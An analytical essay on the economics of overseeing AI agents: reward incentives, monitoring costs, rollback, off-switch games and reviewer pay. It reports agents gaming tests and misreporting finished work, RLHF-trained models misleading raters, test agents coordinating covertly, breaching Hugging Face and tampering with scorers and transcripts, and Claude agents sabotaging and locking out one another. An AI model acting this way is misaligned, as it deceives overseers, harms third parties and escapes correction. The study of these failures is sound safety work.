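With $B_1$ at \$10, $B_2$ at \$15 and $s$ at 0.2, the best reward is \$7. If $s$ rises to two-thirds, the best reward falls to zero, and the employer should pay a flat wage no matter how accurately it can measure the first task. If $s$ is higher still, any reward for measured effort does more harm than good.

An AI agent has no salary and doesn't get tired, so this is only an analogy. Training can still create the same trade-off whenever a step would improve the work but use up a limited budget or risk exposing a failure. Testing a whole program is such a step, because it may reveal a fault that narrow tests would miss. An agent rewarded for passing tests therefore has a reason to write narrow ones. Where careful work and high scores go together, $s$ is negative, and a stronger reward improves both. The danger is greatest in work that is hard to check, where high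 scores are least likely to reflect careful work.

OpenAI paused some model work after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. It later found, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), that agents in one training run had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings when their intended tools were missing or broken, and that some had received positive rewards afterwards. One agent, which had to recreate a program, exploited a flaw to reach the original, copied the answer and was rewarded for succeeding.

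Anderson argues that adding a second grader to look for cheating won't solve the problem while cheating still brings a high reward, because training then rewards subtler cheating. This seems right if training uses the second grader's scores. A developer can avoid some of this pressure by keeping one check out of training and using it only to measure the model. But if she keeps discarding versions that fail the check and trying again, she is still selecting for models that pass it, as in the retry example.

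### One researcher's experience

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes agents pursuing apparent success. Greenblatt had mostly used Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, often on long, very hard tasks without human involvement. In his experience, the agents oversold their work, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly had not. He saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time on some kinds of task.

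In one case, Greenblatt asked an agent to convert a program to a different way of running several operations at once. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but never made the program use them. The existing tests passed because they still tested the old code. In its summary, the agent presented keeping the old versions as a deliberate choice for compatibility. When he asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it had not.

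Reviewing agents helped, but they too sometimes believed the write-ups, even when he had told them to look for the exact kind of cheating that had occurred. He also found that reviewers' ratings could be a poor guide to real progress, partly because runs that involved cheating achieved less but looked better. A company that picks the highest-rated of several runs would then tend to pick one that involved cheating.

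Greenblatt suspects the behaviour came from a jumble of habits that earned rewards in training, and he doesn't think the agents were pursuing a hidden plan. He says it is often hard to tell misaligned behaviour from an innocent mistake. Agents usually admitted the omission as soon as he asked, which fits the middle column of the table better than the last one. But when he required agents to declare their checklists complete before stopping, they sometimes did so falsely.

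These are one person's observations, without a controlled comparison, and Greenblatt expects the problems to be much less common in ordinary, closely supervised programming. Anthropic has since released several newer models. He saw about a 70 percent chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought it very likely to persist in work that even experts struggle to check. His account can help overseers know what to look for, but it can't establish how often they will find it.

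### An early experiment and its failed replication

For a while, the best-known experimental evidence came from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually starts with people rating a model's answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those ratings, and the first model is then trained to give answers with high predicted ratings. The team trained small models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program.

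After training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the outputs, but the outputs were barely more likely to be correct. Approval of wrong answers rose by 24 points on one version of the story task, and approval of faulty programs rose by 18 points. For the programs, training had rewarded passing the two simplest tests available, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly written a few simple tests. The trained model produced faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' tests and were harder to read.

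Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models. A deployer can't assume that a tool for catching deliberate deception will also catch the pursuit of apparent success.

Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll later tried to build on the story experiment and found serious problems, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. The training software had cut the stories so short that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions could not be answered. The reward model never received the stories. When they gave the full text to both the reward model and the model being trained, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes,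 accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training.

They tested only one of the three original setups and did not repeat the study with people. The programming experiment had a milder version of the fault, with about a third of the problems cut short. They also accept that rewarding human approval can teach a model to mislead, but the original numbers are a poor guide to how much ordinary training teaches models to do this.

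The failed replication is itself useful evidence. A reward model without access to the story can only reward an argument for sounding right, so the model it trains gets little extra reward for being right. When both models had the story, correct answers earned more reward. The newer model and other changes also mattered, because the pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy disappeared even when the team cut the story again, though accuracy then stayed close to chance. A reviewer who sees only an agent's summary is in much the same position as the reward model without the story.

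*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) rewarded small models only for changing a receiver's beliefs. In one set of games with a stubborn receiver, fabricated claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. Models trained against a stubborn receiver used false information in nearly 100 percent of cases, compared with 73 percent for those trained against a neutral one. The study does not replicate Wen's result, because it rewarded persuasion openly. But it suggests that a reviewer who is harder to convince without being better able to check the facts may get more fabricated claims instead of better work.

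### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. Wijk and Cotra, who work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated the break-in with Greenblatt. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives the fullest account of what the agents were trying to do.

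The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 percent of the tasks are impossible because the specified flaw doesn't give access to the string. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended them to work separately. About 1,200, usually ones with impossible tasks, found a way to leave each other messages on an internal service. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

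Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right string for any task. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed that the automated scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got the string the wrong way. They therefore put most of their effort into fooling or tampering with the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never set up a transcript check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have got full marks by submitting the strings they already had.

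This result weakens the case for using audits to deter agents. The agents expected an inspection and responded by trying to corrupt the evidence. In Becker's model, an offender weighs an offence against the alternatives, and an agent with an impossible task had no honest way to pass. The threat of an audit might work better where an agent can succeed honestly, or can report an impossible task without being worse off.

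The agents knew that the attack was outside their task, and many planned openly to mislead the scorer, so this was deliberate deception. When the investigators found agents explaining why they wanted to alter their transcripts, the target was always the scorer and never a person, but people rely on the same transcripts. At least a fifth of the agents studied showed a clear interest in tampering with their records, and about 7 percent of the transcripts contained falsified accounts of what the agent had done. All the falsifications that the investigators found were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones designed to be harder to find.

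### What the overseers could not see

OpenAI had several chances to notice. Its agents first used the service to leave notes in May, and an internal team saw some of that activity. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board. The staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. After the agents' traffic brought the service down on July 4, the company took it offline and closed the security holes it had found. Replacing the service also erased the messages. But the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not know about the message board or why it mattered. Testing resumed on July 7, and the agents had a new board the next day.

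People completed one step of an override, noticing something, but not another, understanding it. They treated a group of cooperating agents as a software fault and repaired the software. OpenAI did not detect suspicious activity again until July 19 and linked it to Hugging Face a day later. Hugging Face had already shut the agents out of its systems on July 13.

Individual test results would not have revealed much. Some agents ruined their own runs to gather information for the others, which would look like an ordinary failure on a results page. The agents had also developed a hierarchy that nobody had designed. Wijk and colleagues looked at 30 randomly chosen runs and found that nine had received work that traced back to a single coordinating agent.

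The agents' written reasoning was much more revealing. They wrote excitedly about discovering each other, discussed cheating openly and showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even while working to alter the record of their actions. Such reasoning is about the best evidence an overseer has for telling deception from error. It may become less useful if developers penalize models in training for what their reasoning reveals, and a company that buys agents from a supplier may not be able to see it.

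### What it took to reconstruct the attack

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They worked from about 1.2 million message board entries, most of them fragments of files, and about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If each item took two minutes to read, the two reviewers in the forty-agent company would need more than 190 working days to get through just the 70,000 messages and files.

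The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading, using roughly \$400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, which was shorter than the original text but less reliable. They made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the agents doing the analysis had lied.

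The records had gaps as well. The actions had no timestamps, so the investigators had to estimate them. The first set of about 285 transcripts came from a search for signs of the break-in. The investigators didn't get a broader set, covering the agents that had used the message board, until their third visit. To test its completeness, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had a little over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. This is a good check to copy because it compares two records made in different places, so an agent that falsified its transcript would also have had to alter the board to make them match.

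### How far the incident generalises

OpenAI tested the models under unusual conditions. It disclosed in July that they ran with a reduced tendency to refuse cyber requests, and Anderson notes that the company had intentionally disabled monitoring systems for these tests. OpenAI did this to measure what the models could do at full strength. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. CyberScoop reports that, according to OpenAI, the tendency to compromise infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold with the software and instructions that ChatGPT uses. OpenAI is reporting on its own safeguards here, but their absence very likely made some difference.

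The investigators also could not query the research model, did not study how its behaviour arose in training, and agreed to let OpenAI redact non-public information, though they say that no unexplained redaction affected their conclusions. OpenAI's report adds that the research model had been in training while the earlier message board and unintended internet access were available, so it may have learned that such things were worth looking for.

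An ordinary company is unlikely to face 700 agents attacking another firm, but it may well give an agent an impossible task, score the result automatically and rely on a log the agent can influence. In the invoice example, the manager could ask the warehouse for its own list of deliveries and compare it with the agent's matches. She would find the 12 bad invoices whether the agent had misread them, skipped them or lied about them.

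## What it costs to stop agents that depend on one another

When the manager finds the 12 bad invoices, she has to stop the agent that matched them. By then, other agents may have used its list to schedule payments, update the accounts and tell suppliers when to expect their money. If she stops only the matching agent, the others will keep using bad data. If she stops all of them, she also interrupts good work and leaves some of it half finished.

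### Being ready to stop, and stopping

The company pays the standing cost of an override, $K$ in the affordability formula, even in a year when nobody uses it. This cost includes staff, records, and any delay that pause points add to the agents' work. The cost of use, $U$, includes half-finished changes and agents left idle.

Accepting more delay or work in normal operation often makes a stop easier. If the company holds every payment for an hour before the money leaves, good payments are delayed along with bad ones, but a stop within that hour leaves no money to recover. Records involve a similar tradeoff. Reid and colleagues use the term "foundational controls" for the identity records, logs and shared data that other controls depend on. These are tempting to cut because they don't stop anything by themselves. But without a record of which agents used the invoice list, the manager can't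 stop just those agents and may have to stop all 40.

False alarms can make up most of the cost of use. Suppose, for illustration, that the forty-agent company installs a monitor that flags 90 percent of harmful actions and 1 percent of harmless ones. Each flag stops the agent for 15 minutes while someone investigates. With four harmful actions among 2,000, the monitor causes about 24 stops a day, of which 20 are false alarms. The cost depends heavily on how many other agents have to wait:

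| | No other agent waits | 15 other agents wait |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours lost per day | 6 | 94 |
| Share of all agents' time, in an eight-hour day | 2% | 29% |
| Agent-hours lost per harmful action caught | 1.6 | 26 |

If an hour of an agent's work is worth $20, catching each harmful action costs about $33 when agents work alone and $520 when 15 others have to wait. A monitor that stops a $30,000 payment to the wrong account is worth having in both cases. A monitor that catches $200 mistakes is worth having only when agents work alone, even though it is equally accurate in both cases.

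The company could hold only the flagged action and let the agent continue with other tasks. This interrupts much less work, but it works only if the company knows which other tasks depend on that action, which requires better records.

### Rolling back together

After a stop, agents usually have to return to an earlier state. Suppose it takes $s$ minutes to save a restore point, the agent saves one every $T$ minutes, and stops come every $M$ minutes on average. Saving takes up a share $s/T$ of the agent's time. A stop at a random moment destroys $T/2$ minutes of work on average, which is a share $T/2M$. The total is lowest when these two shares are equal, which gives

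$$T = \sqrt{2sM}, \qquad \text{share of time lost} = \sqrt{\frac{2s}{M}}$$

If each save takes one minute and an agent working alone is stopped once per eight-hour day, it should save about every 31 minutes, which loses 6.5 percent of its time.

If 16 such agents build on each other's unfinished work, all of them have to roll back to the same moment whenever one goes wrong. The group stops every 30 minutes. It should save about every eight minutes, and even then it loses 26 percent of its time. In this model, the share of time lost grows with the square root of the number of agents that must roll back together. If the company can divide the 16 agents into four groups that exchange only finished work, the loss falls to 13 percent.

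The formula is approximate, particularly when stops are frequent, and it omits the time needed to restore the agents. It also covers only work that the company can undo, and restoring a database does not unsend an email or return a payment.

Stopping also costs money when it doesn't fix the problem. In July 2026, OpenAI interrupted testing for three days to repair the service its agents were using as a message board, but the agents had a new board a day after testing resumed. OpenAI also paused some model work after the attack on Hugging Face. A developer that pauses work still pays for staff and reserved computing power, and any team waiting for the model is delayed. Because these costs are easier to see than the harm a pause might prevent, managers are likely to pause later than they should.

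### The off-switch game

This section has so far assumed that agents stop when told to. An agent is corrigible if it lets authorised people correct it and shut it down. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have a reason to be corrigible, even if it had no rule about obeying.

"The Off-Switch Game" describes a robot that wants whatever is best for a person but isn't sure how much the action it is considering is worth to her. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait for her to either let it go ahead or switch it off. Switching the robot off is worth zero to her.

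Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −40 with probability 0.1. If the robot acts without asking, the expected value is

$$0.9 \times 10 - 0.1 \times 40 = 5$$

If the robot asks a perfect reviewer, she approves the action when it is good and blocks it when it is bad. The expected value is then 0.9 × 10, or 9, so her review adds 4. The robot should ask her even though it is 90 percent sure that the action is good.

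More generally, a perfect review adds the smaller of the expected gain from the good cases (here 9) and the expected loss from the bad ones (here 4). It prevents the losses if the robot would otherwise act, or allows the good actions if the robot would otherwise switch itself off. The value of review can't be negative, and it is positive whenever the action could turn out either well or badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a standard result in decision theory, that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off.

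The result depends on a link between the reviewer's choices and the action's value. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to preserve it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because she is unlikely to know when to use it.

Most reviewers are imperfect but still catch some bad actions. Suppose one approves every good action but also 86.4 percent of the bad ones, the rate at which Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands. The expected value with her review is 9 − 0.1 × 0.864 × 40, or about 5.54. She adds only 0.54, compared with 4 for a perfect reviewer.

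### A price for asking

The original game lets the robot ask for free, but real reviews take time. Let $d$ be the share of bad actions that the reviewer blocks, $b$ the share of good actions that she blocks by mistake, and $c$ the cost of asking. In the worked case, asking is worth

$$V = 4d - 9b - c$$

If asking a reviewer reduces the payoff by 1, a perfect reviewer is still worth consulting, but one who blocks 13.6 percent of bad actions is not. She would have to block more than 25 percent of them, without blocking any good ones, to be worth consulting. Even if asking did not reduce the payoff, blocking about 6 percent of good actions would cancel the benefit of blocking 13.6 percent of bad ones. The example assumes that everyone knows the probabilities and payoffs, that nobody can repair the damage from a bad action, and that a blocked action is worth exactly zero.

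Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add a penalty for communication to the off-switch game. The person first tells the robot some of her preferences, and the robot uses them to estimate what she wants. If the robot has no uncertainty and asking carries any penalty, it never asks, even when she is perfectly rational. They advise anyone who values the off switch not to penalise communication with the robot.

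Developers would like to reduce permission prompts, but training an agent to interrupt people less penalizes it for asking. That may be sensible if most interruptions are useless, but the penalty does more damage when the agent is overconfident. Suppose the agent in the worked case estimates a 1 percent chance of a bad outcome when the real chance is 10 percent. It would value a perfect review at 0.4 instead of 4, so a penalty of 0.5 would be enough to stop it asking.

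Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which a robot learned a person's preferences from 30 noisy comparisons. A robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred to the person. Robots that also tracked their uncertainty sometimes deferred, with little difference among the three tracking methods.

### How well the game fits real agents

The game's robot aims only to do what is best for the person. Developers instead train today's language-model agents on many kinds of examples and rewards, and nobody can directly read what such an agent believes about a user's preferences. An agent trained to get high scores might have no reason to accept a shutdown that lowers its score, however uncertain it is about what the user wants. The game is therefore more useful for showing what would give an agent a reason to defer than for predicting whether a given agent will.

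*CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an Alignment Forum post, examines three assumptions behind the result: that the game happens once, that the person is rational and that giving feedback is no burden to her. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the broader framework in which a robot tries to learn and serve a person's goals.) The post shows that small changes to these assumptions can make the robot incorrigible.

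The assumptions also interact. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how much uncertainty a robot needs before it will defer to a fallible person. They assume that its belief about the action's value follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and that the person makes more mistakes when less is at stake. The robot prefers to wait for her if and only if

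$$|\mu| \le \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}$$

where $\beta$ measures how error-prone she is. With $\beta$ at 1, for example, she approves an action worth −1 about 27 percent of the time. If $\sigma$ is 2, the robot waits whenever it expects the action to be worth between −2 and 2. If experience then halves its uncertainty, it waits only between −0.5 and 0.5. A robot that keeps learning about her preferences may therefore ask less and less, even if she is as good a reviewer as before.

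A designer could try to prevent this by making the robot less certain than the evidence warrants, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the robot less useful, and more so when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same dilemma, in which a robot that is too certain may resist being switched off by someone it considers irrational, while one that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful.

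Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge another weakness. In their game, the robot can learn about the action's value only from the person's decision. If it had another source of information, it might disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent a strict ranking of goals. Deferring to people and preserving their access to the off switch are separate goals from the task, and they are weighted heavily enough that the task can't outweigh them. The paper claims guarantees for multi-step games in which the agent sees only part of the situation. This approach doesn't rely on the agent's uncertainty to make it defer, but a developer would still have to train a real agent to follow the ranking.

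The game also treats acting without asking as equivalent to disabling the switch, but a company's agent can make routine payments without asking and still stop at once when someone tells it to. Each request for approval adds to the company's costs, whereas a working switch costs little more when the agents act more often. A company that can't afford to approve each action may still be able to afford a switch, provided someone is likely to notice when to use it.

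### When every agent would wait but the group does not

An agent that waits for approval when working alone may not wait in a group. Agrawal and colleagues extend the off-switch game to several agents that choose at the same time whether to act, wait or switch off. The agents all want the best outcome for the same person, but they may disagree about what that is. An agent is individually corrigible if it prefers to wait when all the others are off. The group is corrigible if waiting is a stable choice for everyone and there is no other stable outcome in which some agent would rather not wait.

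In their main example, two agents each control an advertising campaign, and a marketing manager can stop either one. If both campaigns run, the company splits its budget between them 40 to 60. Each agent expects its own campaign to make a small profit and the other to make a small loss. The manager knows the true profits but sometimes makes the wrong choice. Each cell shows what agent 1 expects the company to earn, followed by what agent 2 expects:

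| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 switches off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 switches off | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If agent 2 is off, agent 1 prefers waiting (0.49) to launching (0.48), and the same is true with the roles reversed, so both are individually corrigible. But if both are waiting, agent 1 does slightly better by launching (0.41) than by continuing to wait (0.39). Agent 2 then does better by launching too (0.10) than by waiting (0.03). Once both have launched, neither gains by going back to waiting, though by their own estimates both would have done better if they had both waited.

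Each agent launches because, if it waits, the manager might run only the other campaign, which the agent predicts will lose money. It doesn't launch out of selfishness or to escape control. If the manager never made mistakes, waiting would always be at least as good as launching.

Whether a group of individually corrigible agents is itself corrigible depends on how their actions combine. If the value of two agents' actions together is the sum of their separate values, the group is corrigible. Agent 2's contribution is the same whatever agent 1 does, so it cancels out when agent 1 compares its options. The same result holds for any number of agents.

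A small departure from this can change the result. Suppose two agents' actions are worth an extra 0.15 when both act. With $\sigma$ and $\beta$ at 1, the threshold is 0.5, so an agent that expects its action alone to be worth 0.4 waits. If it expects the other agent to act, its action is worth 0.55, so it acts too. Two such agents can both act just because each expects the other to.

These examples show that the problem is possible, but not how common it is among real agents. The advertising agents were already close to the threshold, preferring to wait by only 0.01. Agrawal and colleagues say they found similar failures with many other ways of combining actions, but the paper plots only one. Their agents also can't communicate or observe each other before choosing.

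Whether an agent should wait for human guidance also depends on what it expects the other agent to do. An earlier version by Agrawal and colleagues describes two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. If both systems wait for human guidance, each country gets a payoff of 6, and if both act at once, each gets 3. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Both waiting and both acting are stable, because neither country gains if only its own system switches. With these payoffs, a system should wait if it thinks the chance that the other will act is below two-thirds. A credible promise to wait could therefore keep both systems under human control, although in the advertising example one agent would still gain by breaking such a promise.

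A company can also try to arrange its agents' work so that the value each one adds doesn't depend on what the others do. For instance, it could give each advertising campaign a fixed budget, so that launching one doesn't take money from another. The company would then lose the freedom to move money to the better campaign, which is part of the tradeoff for keeping the agents easy to stop.

Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, found that agents don't always ask for supervision more readily when the supervisor is more rational. In their model, each of two agents can choose between two moves or ask a person to choose for it. When each agent has a best move regardless of what the other does, the agents ask more readily if the person is more rational. But the agents may be unsure whether they are playing that kind of game or one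 like rock-paper-scissors, where the best move depends on what the other does. In that case, for some beliefs about which game it is, an agent asks less often as the person becomes more rational. The paper shows this effect in one particular pair of games and doesn't give a simple explanation for it.

Dable-Heath and colleagues also studied a single agent defending a computer network against an attacker. If the supervisor is perfectly rational and shares the defender's goals, almost any uncertainty about the payoffs makes asking her worthwhile. If she chooses by tossing a coin, the defender never strictly prefers to ask. With more moves to choose from, the defender must be more certain of her judgment before it will ask.

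A company that has tested whether each agent stops when ordered should therefore test the group as well. It could run the agents together in an environment where they can do no harm, order some of them to stop, and see whether the others stop, wait or take over the stopped agents' work.

### Three agents with incompatible goals

An experiment by Anthropic shows what can happen when agents treat each other as obstacles. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use. In the experiment, it gave three copies of the same Claude model access to a server and told each to rewrite the program on it in a different language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time.

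With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were interfering on purpose and began to sabotage them. They disabled each other's user accounts and wrote scripts that repeatedly found and shut down competing programs. Some disguised their code as another agent's. One Opus 4.6 agent planned to make its program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone.

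Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realised they had conflicting instructions and agreed a truce, often apologising, removing their malicious code and asking for a human to step in. Mythos 5 agents reached a truce in 98 percent of runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unresolved after four hours.

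Even the more capable Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and only later restored their access and negotiated. A person who needed the server in the meantime could have found the accounts disabled and the program changed. Anthropic points out that capable models can act forcefully more quickly, which leaves less time for someone to intervene before the damage is done.

Even when agents reach a truce, a person may still have to fix the result. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest to see which programming language performed best. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and the losing agents then abandoned their users' instructions. Two of the three users would not get what they had asked for, though no person had decided this.

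No human gave orders during the runs, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have obeyed one. It also used only Claude models and gave them enough access to lock each other out. A company could prevent much of this with little effort by withholding that access and checking for conflicting instructions before the agents start.

An override channel is difficult to design because an agent should stop when an authorised person tells it to, but not whenever another agent does. Anderson warns that training agents to resist exploitation by other agents might make them more attached to their current goals and so less corrigible. One solution is for agents to accept stop orders only through a channel that other agents can't write to. The company then has to maintain that channel and make sure staff can reach it quickly, which adds to the standing cost.

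### Stopping agents that belong to someone else

A company can build such a channel for its own agents, but it can't force another company's agents to use it. Reid and colleagues distinguish three tiers of governance by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share:

| Tier | Who governs the agents | What one company can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs all of them | Any agent in the system |
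| Federated governance | Several organisations follow a shared agreement | Its own agents, and others only as the agreement allows |
| Open environments | There is no central authority | Its own agents, while it can only refuse to deal with others |

Suppose the invoice agent also sends its matches to a supplier's agent, which ships new goods once a match shows that the last order is settled. Under singular governance, the manager could stop both agents and restore both sets of records. If the companies trade through a marketplace with common rules, she can stop her own agent but has to ask the marketplace or the supplier to stop the other. If the agents met on the open internet, she may not know whom to ask.

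Repairing the damage gets harder as more organisations are involved. If undoing a chain of transactions needs the cooperation of five other companies, and each has an independent 90 percent chance of agreeing in time, the chance that all five will is only about 59 percent. The company can improve these odds by agreeing with the others in advance who may suspend an agent, how quickly others must respond and who pays for a false alarm. It must pay to negotiate and test these arrangements even if it never uses them.

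The organisation that notices a problem may also be unable to stop it at the source. Hugging Face could shut OpenAI's agents out of its own systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents themselves.

Reid and colleagues point out that an organisation moves into a higher tier by choosing where to deploy its agents, whatever their technical capability. A company that lacks the resources to coordinate with outsiders can keep more of the work under its own control. For example, its agents could prepare orders and messages freely, but each would wait an hour in a queue the company controls before being sent. Every order would take longer, but the company could cancel it during that hour without anyone else's help.

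## Why deployers may buy too little oversight

A company that holds its agents' orders for an hour bears the whole delay, but the mistakes it cancels would have hurt suppliers and customers too. It may therefore buy less oversight than everyone affected would want. Suppose each harmful action in the forty-agent company causes \$5,000 of avoidable losses on average. Reviewing all 2,000 daily actions at \$2 each costs \$4,000, and catching two of the four harmful ones prevents \$10,000 of losses. But if the company bears only 30 percent of the losses, review saves it just \$3,000, which is less than the \$4,000 cost, so it is better off not reviewing the actions.

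If a deployer bears a share $s$ of the loss, it gains from reviewing an action only when

$$s \times p \times d \times L > c$$

where $p$ is again the chance that the action is harmful, $d$ the detection rate, $L$ the avoidable loss and $c$ the cost of the review. With these numbers, the company has to bear more than 40 percent of the losses before it will pay for reviews.

### Work that is cheap to automate and expensive to check

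Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that the cost of checking will increasingly limit what people can safely delegate to agents. In their model, the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result are

$$c_A = \frac{H}{K(A+P)}, \qquad c_H = w \times \frac{t}{S}$$

Here $H$ is the task's complexity, $K$ is computing power, and $A$ and $P$ are public and private knowledge. For verification, $w$ is an expert's wage, $t$ is the time it takes to learn the truth about a result, and $S$ is the expert's experience.

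If computing power doubles, the cost of automation halves. Verification gets cheaper much more slowly, because people take years to gain experience and some results take years to judge. A compiler finds certain programming errors in milliseconds, but a bad investment may look fine for a long time. Experts also charge more for working faster, so if one with twice the experience works twice as fast at three times the wage, each task costs 50 percent more.

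A firm automates a task if $c_A$ is below the wage it would otherwise pay, and can afford to verify it if $c_H$ is below its budget for safety. This gives four zones, shown here with invented shares of all tasks:

| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | Safe Industrial Zone (30%) | Runaway Risk Zone (30%) |
| Expensive to automate | Human Artisan Zone (30%) | Pure Tacit Zone (10%) |

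In the Runaway Risk Zone, a firm can profit by running agents it doesn't check, while other people bear much of the risk. Catalini and colleagues track this danger with a "measurability gap", the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. The size of the zone itself would be a better measure, because the gap can be misleading. In the table, both shares are 60 percent, so the gap is zero, yet 30 percent of tasks are in the zone.

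The zones follow from the two cost functions, which Catalini and colleagues assume without fitting them to data. Their prediction that the risk zone will grow also depends on computing power and knowledge improving faster than people's ability to verify. That seems plausible, but better checking tools could slow or reverse the zone's growth, as they acknowledge.

The model probably exaggerates the harm from unverified work, because it counts such work as producing nothing useful. In the forty-agent company, 99.8 percent of actions are harmless whether or not anyone reads them. The size of the risk zone depends on who bears the losses as well as on technology, because a firm's share of the losses affects its safety budget. If reviews cost \$2 each, the company's actions are in the risk zone when it bears 30 percent of the losses and in the safe zone when it bears half.

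### Paying someone to watch for rare failures

A company that pays for reviews still has to motivate its reviewers to check carefully. *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, an article from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, describes what Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call the human-AI contracting paradox. As an AI system gets more reliable, a company has to pay more to keep reviewers vigilant, and may prefer a less reliable system or no oversight at all. Yin, Su and Li prove a more general version of this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

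A simple case shows how it works. A reviewer can approve everything without looking, or look properly at a cost to herself of $e$ in effort. The agent is wrong with probability $p$, and a proper look catches a share $d$ of its errors. The company can't observe her effort, so it pays her a bonus $b$ whenever the final result is right. Looking raises the chance of a right result by $p \times d$, so she looks only if

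$$b \ge \frac{e}{p \times d}$$

If the effort is worth \$1 to her and she catches half the errors, the company has to pay:

| Share of actions that are wrong | Bonus or fine needed | Average pay per review, bonuses only | Average pay per review, fines allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | \$20 | \$19 | \$1 |
| 1% | \$200 | \$199 | \$1 |
| 0.2% | \$1,000 | \$999 | \$1 |
| 0.01% | \$20,000 | \$19,999 | \$1 |

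The third column rises because the agent is nearly always right, so the company pays the bonus almost every time, whether or not the reviewer looked. If the company could fine her, it could pay \$2 per review and collect the fine whenever an error got through. A reviewer who looked would lose an average of \$1 per review in fines and keep \$1, enough to cover her effort. As errors became rarer, the fine would grow, but she would pay it less often. The total cost rises along with the bonus because the model assumes that pay can't fall below zero. That assumption is realistic, since few employees could pay a \$20,000 fine for one missed error.

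The threat of dismissal works somewhat like a fine, but only up to the value of the job. If losing the job would cost a reviewer \$20,000, the threat is strong enough at an error rate of 0.01 percent, provided every missed error is discovered. If only one in ten is discovered, the threat is too weak once the error rate drops below 0.1 percent.

The result also depends on the company paying only for correct outcomes. If it paid for each error caught, it would need the same large bonus but would pay it rarely, at an average of \$1 per review. However, at an error rate of 0.01 percent, a reviewer handling 180 actions a day would earn one \$20,000 bonus about every 111 working days. Most people would want steadier pay, and the reviewer would be tempted to report harmless actions as errors.

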